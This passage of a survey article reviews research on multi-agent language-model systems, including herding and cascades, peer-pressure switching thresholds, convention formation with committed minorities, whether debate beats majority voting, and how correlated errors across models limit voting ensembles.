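The close match between prediction and simulation is less surprising because the simulated agents responded only to the post and the two numbers, and Baumann and Starnini had measured their response to exactly these. Baumann and Starnini acknowledge this and argue that the failures are more informative, because these show what a measurement must include. For agents with memories, different personalities or access to their contacts' arguments, f would depend on much more. Even this simple version took about two million queries per post.

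These cascades also differ from those of Bikhchandani and colleagues because the agents had no private signals and no correct answer to find. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) starts from the economists' models and, as its title indicates, concludes that groups of language models are also vulnerable to such cascades.

### How much disagreement changes an agent's mind?

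In majority dynamics, an agent changes its opinion when more than half of its neighbours disagree with it, whichever opinion it holds. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, measured how much disagreement it takes to change a language model's answer. They told a model its previous yes-or-no answer and what percentage of its ten peers had given the opposite one, then asked for its final answer. The questions were about green energy, mandatory vaccination and responsible AI.

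The probability of switching followed an S-shaped curve, low under mild disagreement and then rising steeply. Gemini 1.5 Flash typically switched once about 70 per cent or more of its peers disagreed. GPT-4o-mini switched at only 40 to 50 per cent, so it sometimes adopted a minority's answer. Gemini's threshold also depended on the direction of the change. On questions about its values, it switched from yes to no at 85 per cent disagreement, but from no to yes at only 63 per cent. On questions about its feelings, it switched from yes to no at 63 per cent and from no to yes at 93 per cent.

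An asymmetry of this kind can lead a well-informed group to the wrong answer. Suppose 60 per cent of a large group start with the correct answer, yes. In each round, every agent sees the answers of ten randomly chosen others. Agents who answer yes switch if at least six of the ten disagree, while agents who answer no switch only if all ten do. The share answering yes falls to about 50 per cent after one round and about 32 per cent after two. If all agents switched when at least six of the ten disagreed, the share would instead rise to about 75 per cent after one round.

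Mehdizadeh and Hilbert then placed Gemini agents on ten networks of 100 agents each, with 80 per cent starting with one answer and the rest with the other. The question was whether they felt positive about green energy because of its financial benefits. When the majority started with no, every network reached unanimity in every run, usually within four or five rounds. When the majority started with yes, the outcome depended heavily on the shape of the network. A lattice, where agents hear only from those nearby, reached unanimity in all ten runs, but a fully connected network never did.

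Under majority dynamics, an 80 per cent majority on a fully connected network would win as soon as everybody had updated once. This did not happen because neither side saw enough disagreement to switch. Agents answering "no" saw about 80 per cent disagreement, but Gemini's measured threshold for giving up a "no" on this question was about 95 per cent. Agents answering "yes" saw about 20 per cent disagreement, far below their threshold of 55 per cent.

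Both this study and Baumann and Starnini's gave agents a count of their peers' opinions instead of letting them talk. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) re-examined an experiment by Cho and colleagues in which models had seemed to follow their peers after reading such a count. When the agents had to infer the others' opinions from a discussion, the effect shrank considerably, and in some versions it disappeared. One proposed explanation is that advanced models recognise the count from famous psychology experiments and give the answer the researchers appear to expect. Thresholds measured with counts may therefore not apply to agents that exchange arguments.

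### Conventions and committed minorities

Some groups need to agree on a convention, such as a shared name for something, where any choice will do as long as everyone makes the same one. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated this with 1,000 to 100,000 agents. Pairs of linked agents each chose one of two words and scored points if their choices matched. An earlier study had recorded how likely each of four language models was to choose each word, given its last five interactions. The agents followed these probabilities, which made such large groups practical to simulate.

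For three of the four models, agents with more links reached agreement faster, as expected from the classical theory. Agreement took up to twelve times as long when each agent had only four neighbours as when all agents could meet each other. The fourth model, Llama 3.1 70B, often did not follow this pattern.

The network occasionally changed the outcome as well. With GPT-4o's probabilities, fully connected groups almost always chose "she" over "he", but the largest groups with four neighbours per agent always chose "he". With Llama's probabilities, fully connected groups never settled on "young" or "old", but groups with four neighbours per agent always settled on one of them. This second effect disappeared when the agents kept changing neighbours, so it required lasting relationships, and a method that treats neighbours as a random sample of the population would miss it.

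Passaro and colleagues also added a committed minority of agents that always used the other word. A large enough minority could overturn an established convention, and it generally needed fewer members if they were well connected. Such minorities resemble the small controlling sets of majority dynamics, except that Berger's 18 agents only need to start with the same opinion and may change it later. For most of the models, sparse networks were easier to overturn than fully connected groups, so tests in which every agent interacts with every other can make a system look more robust than it is.

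### Which theorems carry over?

The link between the second eigenvalue and the speed of agreement transfers best, since it held for real messages between agents as well as for numbers. The evidence is limited to one main model, networks of 20 agents, and prompts that told the agents how to weight one another.

Golub and Jackson's theorem also holds for language-model agents that average one another's estimates. To apply it, researchers have to measure the weights agents give one another, including the effects of any software that selects messages. They also have to check that the agents' first estimates are right on average, which is doubtful when all the agents run the same model. For tasks that require combining facts, it is not enough for every agent to have little influence, because the facts also have to reach the agents that need them.

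The main theorem on majority dynamics, by Mossel and colleagues, needs more modification to cover language-model agents. It allows many update rules, but they must treat both options alike, and more support for an option must never make an agent less likely to choose it. Gemini 1.5 Flash violated the first condition because the level of disagreement at which it abandoned its answer depended on whether that answer was yes or no. Mistral 7B violated the second, though only slightly. When an agent had many contacts, its probability of sharing a post sometimes fell as more of them shared it. Threshold models of cascades still apply if the threshold can depend on an agent's number of contacts and on the message.

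Accuracy in the limit of large groups remains untested on these networks. In the five main studies, the groups whose task had a correct answer had at most 24 agents, while the experiments with 50 to 100,000 agents had no correct answer. None of the five had agents with private signals of known quality choose one after another, so they do not test predictions about how often a cascade is wrong or whether rare strong signals can break it. Researchers could test both at modest cost by giving each agent an independent noisy signal and repeating the experiment with larger and larger groups.

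## Should language-model agents discuss before they vote?

Agents facing a hidden profile have to communicate because they hold different facts. Often, though, all the agents have the same question and the same information. They can then answer independently and vote, or discuss the question first, or a developer can use all the available computation on one agent. In this situation, discussion rarely improves the answers enough to justify the extra computation. The exceptions mostly involve agents that can recognise a good argument for an answer that most of them rejected.

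### What discussion adds to a vote

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested five copies of a model on seven benchmarks: arithmetic, school mathematics problems, medicine, formal logic, two tests of everyday reasoning, and judging which of two chatbot replies is better. The copies either voted on their independent answers or first revised them for two rounds after seeing everyone's answers from the previous round.

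| Average accuracy (%) | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Both models | Both, without arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.0 | 62.0 | 67.0 | 65.3 |
| Discussion, then a vote | 73.8 | 69.3 | 71.5 | 70.3 |
| Vote only | 76.9 | 72.4 | 74.7 | 71.4 |

Voting alone raised accuracy by 7.6 points, while discussion followed by a vote raised it by only 4.5. Much of the difference comes from arithmetic, where voting raised the Qwen agents' accuracy from 81 to 99 per cent, but with discussion it was 76 per cent. On the other six benchmarks, discussion reduced the gain by only about one point.

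Longer discussions did worse, averaging 69.1 per cent after five rounds. When a central agent combined the others' answers in each round, the group was less accurate than a single agent. The vote also required much less computation, since it used only the answers the agents gave before the discussion.

### Why the expected belief stays the same

Choi and colleagues explain these results with a version of the Pólya urn. Suppose an agent's urn contains six balls for the correct answer and four for a wrong one, so the agent answers correctly with probability 0.6. The agent then hears five answers, including its own, and adds one ball for each. If all five agents started with identical urns, an average of three new balls are for the correct answer. The urn now contains 15 balls, of which an average of nine are for the correct answer, so the expected probability of a correct answer is still 9/15,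 or 0.6.

In general, let A be the number of balls in the urn, p the share that support the correct answer, and n the number of answers heard. If each of these answers is correct with probability p, then

expected new belief = (A · p + n · p)/(A + n) = p.

A martingale is a process whose expected next value always equals its current value. An agent's belief may rise to 11/15 or fall to 6/15 in one round, but on average it stays the same. The theorem requires the agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it hears from, which is true when identical agents all hear one another.

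The agents also become more alike, which makes the final vote slightly worse. In the example, the probability that a vote among the five agents is right falls from 0.683 before the discussion to 0.675 after one round, because all five have added the same balls to their urns.

These agents count answers and ignore the reasons for them. Discussion helps on average only if a correct answer attracts agents more strongly than an equally popular wrong one. If each correct answer added two balls and each wrong answer one, the expected belief would rise from 0.60 to 0.66 in one round.

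Choi and colleagues tested an extreme case in which any Qwen agent that gave the correct answer kept it from then on. Accuracy after five rounds rose from 71 to 83 per cent, but this method requires knowing the answer. In a practical version, agents kept any answer that matched the majority. This version reached 76 per cent after two rounds, which is no better than voting at the start.

### One agent with the same effort

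Five agents discussing a question use far more computation than one agent answering it once, so a fair comparison gives the single agent as much computation as the group. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) capped the tokens that models could use to reason about questions that require several linked facts. With 1,000 tokens, a single agent was right 41.8 per cent of the time, compared with 38.8 per cent for two agents that answered separately and then criticised each other. With 10,000 tokens, the figures were 42.6 and 42.0 per cent. Discussion did clearly better only at 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning.

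When Tran and Kiela replaced 70 per cent of the tokens in the single agent's context with random ones, it was less accurate than a team that worked through the question in separate steps. Splitting up the work may therefore help when one agent has trouble finding the relevant parts of a confusing text.

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) re-examined nine published studies, including the two above. Multi-agent systems beat a single quick answer in 123 comparisons that also had a voting baseline, but in 53 of these they did not beat the vote. Across all comparisons with votes or baselines with matched resources, the multi-agent systems were 4.2 points less accurate on average. Most of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so this average may understate how well multi-agent systems perform in general.

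Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a new test with Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions. Five agents that discussed each question were right 56.7 per cent of the time and used about 19,600 tokens per question. A vote among 16 independent answers was right 58.1 per cent of the time and used about 14,000 tokens. The difference in accuracy is well within the margin of error, but after discussion the agents all agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4 per cent of questions, compared with 2.4 per cent for five independent answers.

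### Can agents tell a good argument from a popular one?

*When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the main challenge to the martingale result. It compared a vote among 20 answers with a discussion among four agents on a similar budget. Discussion raised average accuracy from 71.6 to 74.8 per cent for Qwen3-4B and from 58.2 to 60.1 per cent for OLMo-3-7B. Most of Qwen's gain came from one set of 60 moral questions, where accuracy rose from 30 to 50 per cent. Its average gain on the other seven sets was only 0.8 points.

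A more direct test supports the theorem's assumption more strongly. Zhao and colleagues took correct and incorrect arguments from earlier discussions, removed all mention of the answers, and matched them in length. Reading the correct argument instead of the incorrect one multiplied the odds of the right answer by more than seven, on average, for both models and on both benchmarks tested. So the agents responded to the content of arguments as well as to the number of supporters.

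Whether this ability makes discussion worthwhile depends on how often it has something to correct. Let v be the share of questions on which the initial vote is right, h the share on which somebody proposes the right answer but is outvoted, and u the share on which nobody proposes it. If discussion corrects a fraction r of the outvoted cases and s of the unproposed ones, but spoils a fraction d of the cases where the vote was right, then

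gain over voting = h · r + u · s − v · d.

For example, suppose a vote without discussion gets 70 per cent of questions right (v = 0.70). On another 15 per cent, at least one agent proposes the right answer but is outvoted (h = 0.15), and on the remaining 15 per cent no agent proposes it (u = 0.15). If discussion corrects 40 per cent of the outvoted cases and 5 per cent of the unproposed ones, but turns 5 per cent of the right votes wrong, accuracy rises by about three percentage points. If it corrects only 20 per cent of the outvoted cases, the gain falls to about a quarter of a point.

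Other work from 2026 tries to make agents favour correct answers. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that the expected belief in the correct answer rises if agents give more weight to confident answers and confidence is correlated with correctness. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) argues that training models for discussion can have the same effect by improving how they criticise what they read. Both results are consistent with Choi and colleagues' theorem because they drop its assumption that agents treat right and wrong answers alike.

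### How often do different models make the same mistake?

Voting can't correct an error that most agents share. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. Among 71 models on one set of questions, this happened 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if models picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a set with more options per question, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so even unrelated models would probably exceed these chance levels. More accurate models' errors matched more often, even after accounting for shared developers.

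To see what this does to a vote, one can put a measured correlation into the formula for effective sample size. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the effective sample size was

9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

The nine models' vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, barely more often than the best single model (71.8 per cent). Kohli estimated that a vote among independent models with the same error rates would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time. Kohli also estimated that ten human annotators would be equivalent to four to six independent ones, depending on the benchmark. But Kohli defined the correct answer as the majority view of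 100 people, so an error that most of them made would have counted as correct.

Correlations can be even higher. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading models, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical among human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between different models' rough estimates of quantities. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.78 between copies of one model on questions with definite answers.

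| Group | Correlation | Effective sample size | Limit for a very large group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 models judging sentences | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 3 models forecasting events | 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 30 estimates from different models | 0.59 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 30 copies of one model | 0.78 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Copies of one model do not influence one another when they answer separately, but their errors still correlate because some questions are harder for the model than others. On any one question, the vote converges on the model's most common answer as copies are added, even if that answer is wrong. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that going from 2 to 30 copies improved votes by only 0.3 to 1.3 points, depending on the benchmark.

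Their agents mostly had to answer before reasoning, which partly explains why voting helped much less than in Choi and colleagues' experiments. The two models that reasoned first gave answers that varied more between attempts, and they gained 3 and 7 points from voting.

As in the earlier cases of shared evidence, the effective sample size does not itself give the accuracy of a vote. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, derive that accuracy from a model in which each agent's judgement is the sum of a shared and a private random part, both normally distributed. If each agent is right with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between their underlying judgements, the error rate of an infinitely large majority is

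Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. Li and Hai measured ρ at about 0.6 between open models of different families. At this correlation, if each agent is right 80 per cent of the time, even an infinite number of them would still be wrong 14 per cent of the time.

### Do the proposed remedies work?

Using models from different families is better than using copies of one model, but a model's family is a poor guide to its independence. In Kohli's study, models from the same company had an average correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for models from different companies. The most correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Keeping only the best model from each company reduced the effective sample size from 2.18 to 1.93.

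*Hidden Clones* (2026) proposes giving each family of related models a single vote, which can still prevent a large family from dominating. With a correlation of 0.9, the votes of eight related models are worth only 1.1 independent votes.

A vote among different models can also be less accurate than the best model alone. Fortuna and Bertalanič chose five different models that did well together on half of the questions and tested them on the rest. The vote was right 83 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for the average member and 87 per cent for the strongest. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84 per cent, while the best model scored 90. On 98 per cent of the questions, at least one model was right, but it cannot be identified from the votes alone.

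Choosing agents that succeed on different questions may be better. Zhao and colleagues made many slightly altered versions of a model and selected four that together solved as many practice questions as possible. In repeated tests, discussions among these agents were 1.5 to 2 points more accurate than discussions among identical ones.

Giving agents different evidence can make their errors more independent, but the agents then have to combine that evidence. In one of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's tests, each of five agents saw only part of the evidence. Voting was right 1 per cent of the time and discussion 18 per cent, on nearly equal budgets. A single agent with all the evidence was right 92.5 per cent of the time, using a small fraction of the tokens. The model was small and bad at sharing facts, so stronger agents would probably narrow this gap. Still, dividing evidence that already fits into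 one prompt seems pointless. Separate agents are more useful when each can look for evidence the others don't have.

Recording agents' answers before discussion takes almost no extra work, and it preserves right answers that discussion may remove. In one of Zhao and colleagues' tests, at least one of four agents initially had the right answer on 84 per cent of questions, and the vote was right on 72 per cent. After five rounds of discussion, the vote was right on 76 per cent, but the share of questions on which at least one agent was right had fallen to 76 per cent too, so hardly any correct minority answers remained for a later check to find. On questions with known answers, a developer can also use the record to compare the vote's accuracy before and after discussion.

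Weighting votes by reliability has helped little. When Kohli weighted the nine models by measured accuracy, the result rose only from 72.0 to 72.2 per cent. The models were about equally accurate, and such weights don't correct for shared errors. Li and Hai had more success changing the number of approvals a panel required. Choosing this number based on how serious it was to wrongly accept or wrongly reject a case cut losses by 13 per cent compared with a simple majority. Allowing for correlated errors cut them by another 3 points.

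### Answers that are easy to check

A correct agent can persuade the others more easily if they can check its answer. The psychologist Ivan Steiner called a task disjunctive if a group succeeds once one member finds the solution and the others recognise it. Fortuna and Bertalanič contrast such tasks with estimation, where a group relies on its members' errors cancelling out.

Working alone, the agents solved 34 per cent of school mathematics problems. Groups of five solved 62 per cent after two rounds of revision in which they saw one another's answers and reasons. On rough estimates of quantities, revision changed accuracy by less than one point. Averaging the estimates of 30 copies of a model raised the share within a factor of ten of the truth only from 32 to 33 per cent. At least one copy was that close on 57 per cent of questions, but the agents had no easy way to recognise the good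 estimate. Averaging the estimates of different models worked better because their biases partly cancelled, and five small models together beat the best of them.

However, the mathematics result is weak evidence of persuasion. The gain was nearly the same with one other agent (26.5 points) as with 29 (26.6 points), and the study did not test agents that revised alone. Because most agents had to answer before explaining themselves, revision also gave them their first chance to reason. A single agent with five times the token budget gained 12.4 points, so extra thinking probably explains a good part of the improvement.

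Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a simple condition for when revision helps. Suppose that in each round a wrong agent becomes right with probability a, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability b, however many others agree with it. Accuracy then moves towards

a/(a + b).

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, the limit is 0.67, so agents who start at 60 per cent improve and agents who start at 80 per cent get worse. If a test accepts 95 per cent of the correct changes and only 5 per cent of the wrong ones, a becomes 0.19 and b becomes 0.005. The limit rises to 0.97, so revision would help both groups.

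A reliable test would also help agents who never talk, since each could propose an answer and the group could keep one that passes. A fair comparison therefore gives the same test to agents who discuss and agents who work independently. *EvoMAS* (2026) comes close to this comparison on a benchmark of real software faults, using a language model as the judge. Its automatically designed teams fixed 42.7 per cent of the faults. Choosing the best of ten independent attempts fixed 37.8 per cent, with a larger token budget, and a majority vote fixed only 30.3 per cent, less than a single attempt. The teams differed from the independent agents in more than discussion, so the result is stronger evidence for organised teamwork than for debate.

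A task can be hard to check even when a proof or calculation exists. On competition mathematics problems, Zhao and colleagues' groups of OLMo agents could not reliably recognise correct solutions that their own members had produced. On 3 to 6 per cent of questions, at least one agent proposed the right answer but was outvoted. Discussion could have corrected these votes, but it made the groups less accurate.
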